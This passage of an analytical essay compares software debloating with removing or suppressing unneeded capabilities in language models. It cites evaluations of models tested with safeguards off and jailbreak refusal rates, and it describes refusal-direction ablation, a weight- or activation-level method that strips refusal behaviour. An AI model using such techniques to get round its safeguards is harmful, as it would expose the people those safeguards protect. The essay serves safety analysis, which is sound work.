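# Unused and suppressed capabilities of language models as an attack surface

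## Unused functions in programs and in language models

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which gives it far more abilities than any one customer will use. A shop that uses such a model on its help page to give polite answers about refunds also gets a system that can write software, discuss virology and, with the newest models, break into computer networks.

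Attackers exploit software features that nobody at a given site uses. If capabilities that a deployed model never needs endanger it in the same way, some of the remedies that security engineers have developed for programs may also work for models.

### Bloat in programs

The attack surface of a system is all the points and functions that an attacker can reach and try to misuse, such as a login form, a network port, or the code that opens an image attached to an email. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets the attacker make the system do something its owner did not allow. When someone reports a vulnerability in widely used software, it normally gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Engineers call the entry, and loosely the flaw itself, a CVE.

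OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a recent vulnerability, CVE-2026-15903, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in web pages. V8's compiler skipped a safety check when converting values to integers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in an array, an attacker could read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. V8 is part of Chrome's attack surface because any web page can contain code for it to run.

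Chrome's users need JavaScript, but a good deal of other code on a computer serves no one who uses that computer. Engineers call this code bloat. In *Sok*, a survey of research on debloating software, Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani (2024) link bloat to the practice of building programs from third-party libraries, each of which brings its own dependencies and vulnerabilities.

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) divides bloat into two types. Type I is code that no user needs, so an engineer can remove it without changing the program's behaviour for any intended use. The most common case is library code that the computer loads into memory alongside a program that never calls it. Type II is code that only some users don't need. For example, support for an obsolete image format is bloat in an office that has no such files but essential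 in an archive.

Type II bloat is harder to deal with because somebody has to specify which behaviours to keep, and the same code can be bloat under one specification but not another. Brown and colleagues describe three specifications for a file compression tool. The aggressive one keeps only the code for compressing a file and writing it to disk, the moderate one also keeps decompression and the integrity test, and the conservative one drops just a few peripheral features.

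An attacker cares less about the type of unused code than about whether it can be made to run. Dead code is code that no path through the program reaches. Brown and colleagues classify it as Type I bloat and note that compilers already remove it very effectively. Nobody in the office uses the decoder for the obsolete image format, but it runs as soon as an outsider emails a file in that format and someone opens it, which exposes the office to any flaw in the decoder.

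A library function that is loaded but never called by the program is an intermediate case. No ordinary input triggers it, but it is in memory, so an attacker who has already taken control of the program through another flaw can jump to it. For the same reason, some debloating tools block operating-system functions that a program never calls. Whether an attacker can reach a piece of code therefore depends on what the attacker can already do, and the same is true of language models.

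### What a model consists of

A language model has no list of functions to inspect. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to compute other numbers called activations. The weights hold whatever the model has learned and stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations are computed anew for each input.

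The activations that matter most here form the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Write hₗ for that vector as it enters layer l, and fₗ for what the layer computes from the stream at that position and the earlier ones. Then

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ

and after the last layer the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Since each layer only adds, what an early layer writes remains available to the later ones unless one of them cancels it. It also means that anybody who can add a vector of their own partway up the stack changes the input to every layer above.

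A language model produces a refund letter and a virology lesson using the same layers and the same residual stream. An engineer who wants to remove an image decoder from a program can usually find the files that contain it, but a language model has no separate file for its knowledge of virology.

Adding vectors directly to the stream requires white-box access, which lets a person read and change the model's weights and activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, has this access. Subscribers to a hosted service such as ChatGPT have black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. A black-box attacker is like an outsider who emails an image and hopes that something opens it. A white-box attacker is more like someone who already controls the running program, so the fact that nothing calls a function is not much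 of an obstacle.

### Available, suppressed or filtered

A deployment can leave much of a model's ability unused. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and presents it as a tool for demanding professional work, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment of the model's biological capabilities, gives it a score of about 61% on a difficult virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. A vaccine laboratory might use that ability, but a firm that rents the model to tidy its spreadsheets has no use for it. In Brown and colleagues' terms, nearly everything a general-purpose model can do is therefore Type II bloat for somebody, and it is hard to think of a skill that would count as Type I. Even breaking into networks has legitimate customers, since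 companies pay people to attack their systems and report what they find.

That virology score counts only the questions the model answered, with OpenAI's external filters turned off. It measures what the model can do, which may be more than a customer can get it to do. An unneeded capability can be in any of three states.

A capability that a deployment does not need may still be available to users. For example, a model that answers questions on a shop's help page will write a sonnet or a sorting algorithm for anyone who asks, unless the shop has taken steps to prevent it. Most unneeded capabilities are available in this way, and most are harmless.

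A capability may be suppressed, meaning that the model still has it but the developer has trained the model not to show it. The usual sign is a refusal. This training changes the weights but often does not delete the capability.

A filter outside the model may also block a capability. The filter is typically a classifier, a separate and smaller model that checks requests or answers and stops those it classifies as dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a product that combines trained refusals in the model with system-level classifiers, backed by offline detection of misuse. Some of OpenAI's classifiers use the model's activations, but they are still external because an operator can switch them off without changing the model's weights.

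Software has rough equivalents: a feature left on, a feature disabled by a setting but still installed, and a feature behind a firewall. The states can overlap, and a suppressed capability and a filtered one look much the same to a user. Distinguishing them requires a test with one layer removed.

SecureBio ran such a test on GPT-6.2 Astra, using variants with the same underlying checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and different safeguards. The task was to evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous sequences. A variant with no biological safeguards of either kind refused nothing and scored 69.8%, which showed that the model had the capability. An early variant with only the outside classifiers off refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models in that configuration had refused 100%. Trained suppression was therefore almost absent on this task, leaving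 the classifiers to block nearly all the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request with the classifiers off. The versions with every production safeguard on refused 100% throughout, so a tester with black-box access to those alone would have seen no difference.

OpenAI's figures for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show the opposite pattern. OpenAI measured how often the model completes requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing authentication. It completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the outside filters removed, a configuration OpenAI offers to vetted defenders through its Daybreak programme. Nearly all the restraint on these requests was therefore in the model itself, though the filters may still help against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. After OpenAI trained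 the model further to produce GPT-5.6-Cyber, the rate rose to 95.0%.

That jump reflects more than lifted suppression, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some security tasks. But the completion rate measures only how often a model responds. On tests of skill, the gap was much smaller and did not always favour the new model. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a harder exploit test in its standard setting, and on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have already had much of the ability, even though it refused 98% of the requests that called for it.

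These cases also show a limit of the comparison with software. The image decoder is dangerous because it has a bug, and the likely victim is the office that installed it. A model's skill at attacking networks is dangerous even without a bug, since it does the most damage when it works perfectly, and the victim is often someone other than the company running the model.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for testing attackers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

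The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login credentials for its domains. The model was told to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research domain, and got no further guidance. It formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired its own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

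AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that AISI tested the models "with cyber safeguards disabled". Removing a filter doesn't add skills, so the successes came from the models and the tools around them. What the results show about the public versions depends on which safeguards were disabled. If only the outside filters were off, the tested weights were probably close to the ones OpenAI released a few days later. If OpenAI had also trained the refusals away, as it did for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the tested weights differed from the public ones, and the safer conclusion is that the public models could show the capability after a modest amount of further training. In either case, it would be a mistake to call the capability absent from the released models.

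The results may also overstate how strong the capability is, because no human defenders were watching, AISI had turned off one family of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services more easily than the designers intended. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks better tooling, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards were off too, so its failure suggests a real lack of skill. Still, those changes might have helped it as well, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill than a success is that it has one.

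GPT-6.2 Astra is easy for the public to get, but access to its attack skills is more restricted. Rojas lists Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers as having the model from the day of release, and developers can pay to use it through OpenAI's API. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports stricter cyber safeguards that may interfere with some legitimate security testing. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described a public version restricted to defensive tasks such as reviewing code, with exploit creation blocked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an additional model, trained to refuse a broader range of requests, for users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk. OpenAI offers more permissive access through Daybreak, where it verifies identities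 and monitors use.

So an ordinary subscriber faces at least two barriers, the model's trained refusals and the outside classifiers, but neither makes the capability dead code. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% did not necessarily produce a usable attack, and the outside classifiers might still stop one. But some inputs do get past the trained refusals, so the capability is more like the image decoder behind a good mail filter than code that nothing can call.

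Software security has three remedies for functions that a deployment does not need. Removal deletes the function. In a model, this means taking the ability out of the weights, or keeping it from forming by leaving material out of the training data. Isolation keeps the function but separates it from the rest of the program. For example, the tool Cimplifier, described in Alhanahnah and colleagues' survey, splits one packaged application into several that each hold a portion of it. To isolate a skill in a model, the skill would have to sit in parts that a developer can detach. Reachability analysis traces which functions can call which, to determine whether any path leads from an attacker's input to the unused one. In a model, the equivalent question concerns the internal states an input can produce.

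## How unused code is exploited and what removing it achieves

Deleting unneeded code prevents attackers from exploiting that code, but the experiments only partly support the idea that deletion is the safest of these remedies. How much it helps depends on how an attacker would have used the code and on whether anyone can predict what the program's users will need.

### Triggering a feature directly

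The simplest way to attack an unused feature is to use it. Symfony, a toolkit for building websites in the programming language PHP, long accepted two headers (extra lines a browser can send with its request for a page) that let the sender override the address in the request. They existed to support IIS, Microsoft's web server. An attacker could request a public page while naming a restricted page in the header. A firewall or cache in front of the site would check the public address and let the request pass, and Symfony would then return the restricted page.

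A site that did not run IIS had no use for these headers but was still vulnerable. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, notes in its entry on the flaw, *CVE-2018-14773* (2018), that Symfony never checked which server it was running on, so anybody who could send a request could trigger the code. Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis point out in *Less is More* (2019) that the publishing system Drupal had the same flaw because it used Symfony's libraries, and that Symfony's vulnerable lines derived from another framework, Zend. According to Red Hat, the fix dropped support for both headers, which made it a small case of debloating.

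Two other famous flaws were in features that most of the affected systems didn't need. Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was in the encryption library OpenSSL. A feature called heartbeat let one computer check that its connection to another was still alive by sending a short message for the other to send back. The code didn't check the length that the sender gave for the message. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever was next to the message in memory, sometimes including passwords or private keys. Few websites needed heartbeats, but OpenSSL enabled them by default.

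Log4Shell was a 2021 vulnerability in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to write logs. When a log message contained a certain kind of lookup expression, Log4j contacted the server named in the expression and could load and run code from there. An attacker only had to get a program to log some text, which is easy when programs log usernames and search terms. Log4Shell is a closer parallel than Heartbleed to a language model's dangerous skills, because the lookup did roughly what its developers designed it to do. Developers fixed Heartbleed by adding a length check, whereas one emergency remedy for Log4Shell was to delete the file that contained the lookup.

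Disabling a feature does not always stop attackers from exploiting its code. Amin Azad and colleagues give the example of Total Donations, a plugin for the blogging software WordPress. Attackers could still call its vulnerable code after a site's owner had disabled the plugin, because the files remained on the server. They also describe a flaw in PHPUnit, a package that programmers use to test code and that a website's visitors never need. Some applications shipped with such packages anyway, and if a site's owner had misconfigured the server so that outsiders could reach the package's folder, those outsiders could use PHPUnit to run their own commands.

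Dormant code can also do damage without an attacker. In a 2013 order against Knight Capital, an American trading firm, the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes how an obsolete function cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight's order-routing software contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 its engineers installed new software that reused the flag, a marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg, but they missed one of eight servers, where the flag still activated the old function.

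On 1 August 2012 that server responded to the flag in the old way and ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete. While trying to stop the losses, Knight's staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made things worse because the old code on those servers then responded to the flag too. Nobody had touched Power Peg that summer, but a change elsewhere in the system had made it reachable again. An engineer who leaves code in place because nothing calls it therefore has to check after every update that this is still true.

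### Chaining gadgets

An attacker can also use code that no ordinary input triggers. Suppose a flaw lets the attacker overwrite part of a program's memory. Operating systems now commonly block programs from executing memory they can write to, so the attacker often can't run malicious instructions written there. Attackers get around this by reusing instructions already in the program.

In return-oriented programming, the best-known form of this technique, the attacker picks out gadgets, which are short runs of existing instructions that end in a return. A return makes the processor take its next address from the stack, an area of memory that stores where to resume when a function finishes. An attacker who controls the stack can fill it with the addresses of chosen gadgets, so that each gadget's return sends the processor to the next one. One gadget might load a number into a register, a storage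 slot inside the processor, and a later one might call the operating system to start a program. *Is Less Really More?* (Brown and Pande, 2019) also describes variants that chain gadgets through jump and call instructions and don't need the stack.

None of these fragments is malicious, and most come from functions that work correctly. The attacker gets in through a flaw elsewhere, and unused code gives them more fragments to use.

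Some PHP applications turn user-supplied text back into program objects, so an attacker who controls the text can choose which objects PHP creates. PHP runs certain functions automatically, for instance when it disposes of an object, and attackers chain these functions together as gadgets. At one time they could use only the classes (templates for objects) that the vulnerable file had already loaded. PHP 5 introduced automatic loading, which spares programmers from listing every file they need. Amin Azad and colleagues note that it also lets an attacker use any class in the application, including those in packages the site never uses.

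A language model has no literal gadgets, but a dangerous skill such as breaking into networks draws on ordinary skills that many customers need, like programming and reading technical manuals. Deleting the dangerous skill might leave most of the skills it draws on intact.

### From specification to validation

Brown and colleagues divide debloating into six stages. The user writes a specification of the behaviour to keep or remove, and gives it to the tool together with the program. The tool works out which code belongs to which behaviour, transforms the program by cutting or blanking out the unwanted code, and outputs the new version. The user then tests whether the new version behaves as intended, and starts again if it doesn't.

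How much work the specification takes depends on the type of bloat. A tool that removes only Type I bloat, the code that no user needs, can trace which library functions the program could call and delete the others, so its user has nothing to specify. For Type II bloat, which some users need and others don't, the specification usually consists of test cases, example runs that exercise every feature worth keeping. Brown and colleagues estimate that writing them can take several hours for a non-trivial program, since they have to cover unusual inputs, error handling and security checks as well as the main features. Some tools that work through a compiler need just one example command. The compiler treats the settings in that command as permanent and removes the code they rule out. Setup usually takes less than an hour, but the resulting program can do only one job.

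Amin Azad and colleagues carried out the whole procedure on four popular PHP applications: phpMyAdmin (database management), MediaWiki (wikis), Magento (online shops), and WordPress. To learn how people use them, they searched the web for tutorials and turned 46 of them into 302 scripted tasks, such as deleting a database or posting a comment. They also ran a crawler that followed links, a program that clicked and typed at random for 12 hours for each type of user, and a vulnerability scanner that sent malicious input. Throughout, a profiler recorded which lines of PHP the server executed.

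The team then deleted every file in which no line had run or, in a finer version of the method, every function that had not run. They replaced the deleted code with a placeholder that stops the application and logs the request. They reran the scripted tasks and the random clicking so that the log would show any mistaken deletion that affected either.

Deleting files cut the code by 33.1% on average, and deleting functions cut it by 46.8%. Third-party packages shrank the most. Three of the applications relied on such packages in their newest versions, and each lost at least 84% of its package code. In phpMyAdmin, 38 of 45 packages were removed entirely. The three applications also included six packages with publicly known gadget chains. Deleting files broke the chains in four of these packages, and deleting functions broke them in all six.

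To measure the security gain more directly, the team located 69 known vulnerabilities in the source code, prioritizing the most severe since 2013, and checked which ones the deletions had removed.

| Application | Known vulnerabilities | Removed by deleting files | Removed by deleting functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| phpMyAdmin | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| MediaWiki | 21 | 8 | 10 |
| Magento | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| WordPress | 20 | 0 | 2 |
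| All four | 69 | 13 | 27 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in vulnerabilities of up to 60%, applies only to phpMyAdmin. Across all four applications, the finer method removed 39% of vulnerabilities, or a third (21 of 63) when counting only those an attacker could exploit under the default settings. Four of the eight working exploits the team tried failed against the debloated versions.

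Debloating helped WordPress little because most of its vulnerabilities were in core functions such as logging in and handling comments, which the team could not delete. All three cryptographic flaws in the sample survived for the same reason. One was in phpMyAdmin's encryption of cookies, which the application has to check on every page. Debloating worked better on flaws in obscure features. Amin Azad and colleagues suggest that people have already found the shallow bugs in mature software, so the rest tend to be in code that few people use. That would make debloating more valuable for old programs than for new ones, though WordPress is an old program and benefited little.

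### Rare but necessary behaviour

All these figures depend on the recorded usage, which can miss things that users will want later. *Minimalist* (Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2019 tool with small variations on the recorded tasks, such as a different choice in a drop-down list, and up to 33% of the users' actions failed. For example, the scripts had uploaded only a PNG image to WordPress, so the tool deleted the code for every other kind of media file, and the site then accepted only PNG images.

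In phpMyAdmin, deleting unused code removed a vulnerability and broke a feature at the same time. The application exports database tables in many formats, and Jahanshahi and colleagues count 18 CVEs that affect this feature. One of them let an attacker run PHP commands by giving a database a specially crafted name and exporting it as a PHP array. The scripts had exported a table only as an SQL file, so the 2019 tool deleted the exporters for every other format, including PDF, CSV and the vulnerable PHP array. The tool could not identify which formats were dangerous, and it was credited with removing the vulnerability because it had deleted nearly the whole export feature.

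Jahanshahi and colleagues built their own tool, Minimalist, to avoid this. It analyses the application's source code to build a call graph, a map of which functions can call which. It then uses the web server's access logs, which list the pages visitors have opened, and keeps all the code those pages could reach, even if no one has used it yet. Call graphs are hard to build for PHP because a program can work out a function's name while running and then call it. Minimalist narrowed 99.95% of the calls down to one function or a limited set. An analyst had to annotate the rest by hand, which took the team less than 20 hours for the first version of each application.

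A tool that removes less code also leaves more vulnerabilities in place. In tests on several versions of WordPress, phpMyAdmin, Drupal and Joomla, with 45 known vulnerabilities in total, Minimalist removed 18% of the code and 17 of the vulnerabilities, while the 2019 tool removed 53% of the code and 33 of the vulnerabilities.

Minimalist's versions were more reliable, but how reliable depends on what counts as an error. The team sent 1,055 varied requests to pages covered by the logs, and none hit deleted code. However, about 12% of the 7,238 tests in the official WordPress and phpMyAdmin test suites failed. The team examined 52 of these failures and judged that all resulted from correct deletions, since no page in the logs could reach the missing functions. That judgement assumes that the logs show everything users need, but a visitor could still find a page broken if nobody opened it during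 the logging period.

*AnimateDead*, by Amin Azad, Jahanshahi and colleagues, describes another tool from 2023, which analyzes each page in more depth. The tool is an emulator that runs a PHP application with placeholders for the user's input and the database's contents. When a decision depends on a placeholder, the emulator follows every branch that might be possible. It switches to actual values only when it has to, for instance to determine which file to load next. Running a program with this mix of concrete and symbolic values is called concolic execution.

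On WordPress's login page, for example, the recorded scripts had logged in successfully, so the 2019 tool deleted code that handles a failed login, along with the "forgot password" function. AnimateDead also followed the other branches and kept both. In random testing with about 92,000 requests, no page in the logs called a function that AnimateDead had deleted, while the 2019 tool produced 15 errors from such calls.

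AnimateDead removed 47% of the code on average across four applications, compared with 55% for the older tool. It left 7 of phpMyAdmin's 20 known vulnerabilities, while the older tool left 4. Both left 13 of 20 in WordPress. The three extra vulnerabilities AnimateDead left in phpMyAdmin were in code that users could legitimately reach, such as the function for importing a zip file. So AnimateDead gave up less security than Minimalist did to keep the software working, though the two teams used different applications and versions. AnimateDead took most of a day to analyse some pages.

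In 2019, the older tool removed 12 of 20 vulnerabilities from phpMyAdmin and 2 of 20 from WordPress, but in the comparison with AnimateDead it removed 16 and 7, respectively. The number of vulnerabilities removed evidently depends on the experimental set-up as well as the tool.

Better analysis can work out what else a page might do, but someone still has to decide which pages matter. Giving each group of users its own reduced version narrows that decision but doesn't remove it. A developer removing a skill from a language model faces a harder version of the same problem. The developer also has to show by example what the model should keep, but has no ready-made call graph to consult when the examples miss something.

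### New gadgets from deleted lines

Brown and colleagues think that counting known vulnerabilities is a poor way to judge debloating. A known flaw normally has a patch, and installing it takes less effort and carries less risk than debloating. Defenders hope debloating will protect them against flaws that nobody has found yet. Whether a deletion removes such a flaw depends mainly on where the flaw is and what the users need, and has little to do with the quality of the tool. They also cite a case in which a tool eliminated some known vulnerabilities but brought back others that programmers had fixed years before.

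This criticism seems right about comparisons between tools, but a little harsh on the measure itself. Old vulnerabilities give some idea of where a particular program's flaws tend to be. A result like WordPress's 2 out of 20 is a useful warning that the next flaw will probably be in code that nobody can delete.

Counting gadgets is even more misleading. Several developers of debloating tools had reported the number of gadgets removed as evidence of better security. Brown and Pande tested this in 21 scenarios, using two tools that delete source code before compilation. They used CARVE to debloat four software packages at three levels of aggressiveness, and CHISEL to debloat nine command-line programs. The number of gadgets fell in every scenario, by 2% to 84%.

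But debloating also introduced new gadgets. Between 33% and 72% of the functional gadgets in each debloated program, which carry out an attacker's computations, were not in the original. (The paper's text gives 35% as the lowest share, but its table lists two scenarios at 33%.) The total still fell, so a simple count would not reveal the new gadgets.

Deleting source code can produce new machine instructions because the compiler retranslates the remaining code. Brown and Pande show this in `curl_version`, a short function in libcurl, a library for transferring data. When they removed eight lines of its source code, a jump instruction that had separated the function's last blocks disappeared, and three blocks merged into one. The compiler then had more freedom to rearrange the instructions in the merged block for speed.

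A gadget can start at any instruction from which the processor continues to the return, so the end of one function contains several gadgets. In the table below, `pop` moves a value from the stack into a register, `add rsp` skips over part of the stack, and `lea` puts an address into a register.

| Gadget | Original | Debloated |
|---|---|---|
| `add rsp,0x18; pop rbx; pop rbp; ret` | yes | no |
| `pop rbx; pop rbp; ret` | yes | yes |
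| `pop rbp; ret` | yes | yes |
| `add rsp,0x8; lea rax,[address]; pop rbx; pop rbp; ret` | no | yes |
| `lea rax,[address]; pop rbx; pop rbp; ret` | no | yes |

The shorter function therefore offers four gadgets where the longer one offered three.

These are only the gadgets that begin where a compiled instruction begins. On common PC processors, instructions vary in length, and an attacker can make the processor start reading in the middle of one. The original ending of `curl_version` is the bytes `48 83 c4 18 5b 5d c3`, which form the gadget in the top row of the table. If the processor starts at the fourth byte, it instead reads an instruction that subtracts from a value in memory, followed by a return. Recompiling the function replaces these accidental gadgets with new ones, which nobody can spot in the source code.

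New gadgets matter only if they let an attacker do something new, so Brown and Pande also measured which operations the gadgets could perform. They used three lists of operations: 11 needed for a practical exploit, 35 for an exploit that also copes with randomised memory addresses, and 17 for arbitrary computation. In four of the 21 scenarios, the debloated program's gadgets could perform more of the operations on at least one list than the original's could. The most aggressively debloated version of libcurl lost 40% of its gadgets, but the number of practical exploit operations they could perform rose from 9 to 10 of the 11.

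When Brown and Pande debloated libcurl more lightly, the attacker gained operations on two of the lists and one extra gadget for calling the operating system. The researchers undid most of this by restoring support for two families of transfer protocols, which left the library with fewer gadgets for calling the operating system than the original. The revised version gained one gadget of another specialised kind, but it duplicated an existing one.

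The one consistent benefit of debloating was that it moved or altered almost every remaining gadget. An exploit that relied on gadget addresses in the standard program would therefore very probably fail on the debloated one, and the attacker would have to obtain the debloated version and start again. This protection comes from changing the program and has little to do with how much code is removed.

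PHP debloaters should largely avoid creating new gadgets, because deleting one PHP function leaves the text of the others unchanged. Language models are more like compiled programs, because further training to remove a skill adjusts weights that other skills also use. The developer therefore has reason to test the result as a new model rather than assume that only the removed skill has changed.

### Ten tools on twenty programs

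Brown also led a much broader test, which began with 31 debloating tools for C and C++ programs. The team could obtain the source code of 24 and get 17 of them to run. They ended up with ten, dating from 2018 to 2023, that they could apply to new programs without a commercial licence or a great deal of manual work. They tried these on 20 programs: ten simple ones, such as the text search tool grep, six of medium complexity, and four complex ones, including the web server nginx and the image processor ImageMagick.

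On the medium and complex programs, only 22% of the attempts produced a version that could complete a performance test of the features it had to keep. Including the simple programs raised the figure to 42.5%. The tools often produced programs that crashed, gave errors or ran forever.

Passing this test shows only that a program handles the inputs in the test. The team therefore built a tool called DIFFER that gives the same input to the original program and the debloated one and compares their outputs. The outputs should match when the input concerns a feature the user wants to keep, and differ when it concerns one that should be gone. DIFFER can also vary the inputs automatically, a method called fuzzing, to test cases that nobody thought to include.

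The team ran DIFFER for up to 12 hours on each of the 90 debloated programs that had passed the performance test. DIFFER found crashes or errors in 25 of them. Of the other 65, 39 still contained features that debloating should have removed. The remaining 26 programs, 13% of all debloating attempts, worked and no longer contained those features.

Of the 26 successes, 20 came from tools that delete only uncalled library code, which need no specification and succeeded in half of their 40 attempts. Tools that rely on a specification succeeded in six of about 160 attempts, five of them on simple programs. This difference is consistent with the specification being the hard part, but these tools also have to make more delicate cuts because they remove pieces of the program itself.

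The debloated programs were not much safer by the team's measures either. Most tools made little difference to the range or quality of the gadgets available, and one, TRIMMER, gave attackers an average of 3.5 more classes of operation on the complex programs. The consistent gains were that most programs shrank and gadgets moved to new addresses. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the tools may also have removed undiscovered vulnerabilities, which nobody can count. They had helped create two of the ten tools, but one of those failed on every program, so there is little sign that they favoured their own work.

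Debloating appears to work better for websites than for other software partly because some teams looked harder for errors than others. The tests of the web tools counted calls to deleted functions but did not compare every output with the original application's. The web tools also have an easier job. A PHP application that calls a missing function can stop and log the request, as it did in Amin Azad and colleagues' experiment, whereas a compiled program with missing code may carry on with wrong data. Among the tools that Brown and colleagues surveyed, only CARVE lets a programmer replace the deleted code, for example with an error message, and the programmer has to write and maintain the replacement by hand.

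The 39 programs that still had their unwanted features are the most instructive failures for anyone working on language models. A tester who checked only that the programs still worked would have accepted all of them. DIFFER detected them by requesting the features that should have been gone. This is a fairly good test for a program, because a program that no longer contains a feature cannot produce its output. A developer can also ask a language model for a removed skill, but a refusal is weaker evidence that the skill is gone, since it may only be suppressed.

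## How training suppresses a capability without deleting it

Developers teach a model to refuse certain requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. This training is not intended to remove the skill needed to fulfil those requests, whereas unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make the model lose the skill itself. In both cases, the developer defines a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it. What happens to the skill depends largely on what the loss measures.

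### Refusal as a direction in the residual stream

In the simplest form of refusal training, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and minimises −log p(refusal | request), where p is the probability the model gives to the refusal. The loss approaches zero as the refusal becomes certain, regardless of what the model knows about the subject.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied how 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, represent refusal internally. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the token positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For each layer and position they averaged the vectors in each group and took the difference:

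r = mean of h over harmful instructions − mean of h over harmless instructions

This gave one candidate vector per layer and position. The team tried the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. To remove it from the model's activations, they scaled it to length one, written r̂, and replaced every residual-stream vector h with

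h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

The dot product r̂ · h measures how far h extends along the refusal direction. The formula subtracts the component of h in that direction and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

Removing the direction r at all layers and positions made the models largely stop refusing a separate set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that information on the subject could be dangerous.

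Removing the direction did little harm to the models' other abilities. When Arditi and colleagues built the same change into the weights and ran standard tests, Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell by one to three and a half points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because its questions resemble ones that models refuse. Refusal in these models seems to have been a small addition that left their underlying abilities in place.

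Later work has complicated the claim that there is only one such direction. Arditi and colleagues warned that their vector might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal just after it. They also found that a jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

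*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In every model tested, the search found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all combinations of several perpendicular directions with non-negative weights, and every direction inside these cones controls refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion weights. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of the 11 still had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, for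 example by making a moral judgement or remarking that it has no body.

Removing a direction gave less uniform results. The direction computed from general safety refusals reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. A single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. Arditi and colleagues had tested only harmful instructions, while these categories include questions that are too vague to answer or ask for something the model can't do. So one direction is nearly enough if it is computed from varied enough examples, but it summarizes several related mechanisms. Researchers still find this summary useful. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026), for example, uses the same difference of means.

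Models may already pick up these mechanisms from ordinary text, in which case refusal training would mainly strengthen them. Joad and colleagues cite evidence that base models, which have had no chat training, already refuse some requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them.

### Losses that make an answer less likely

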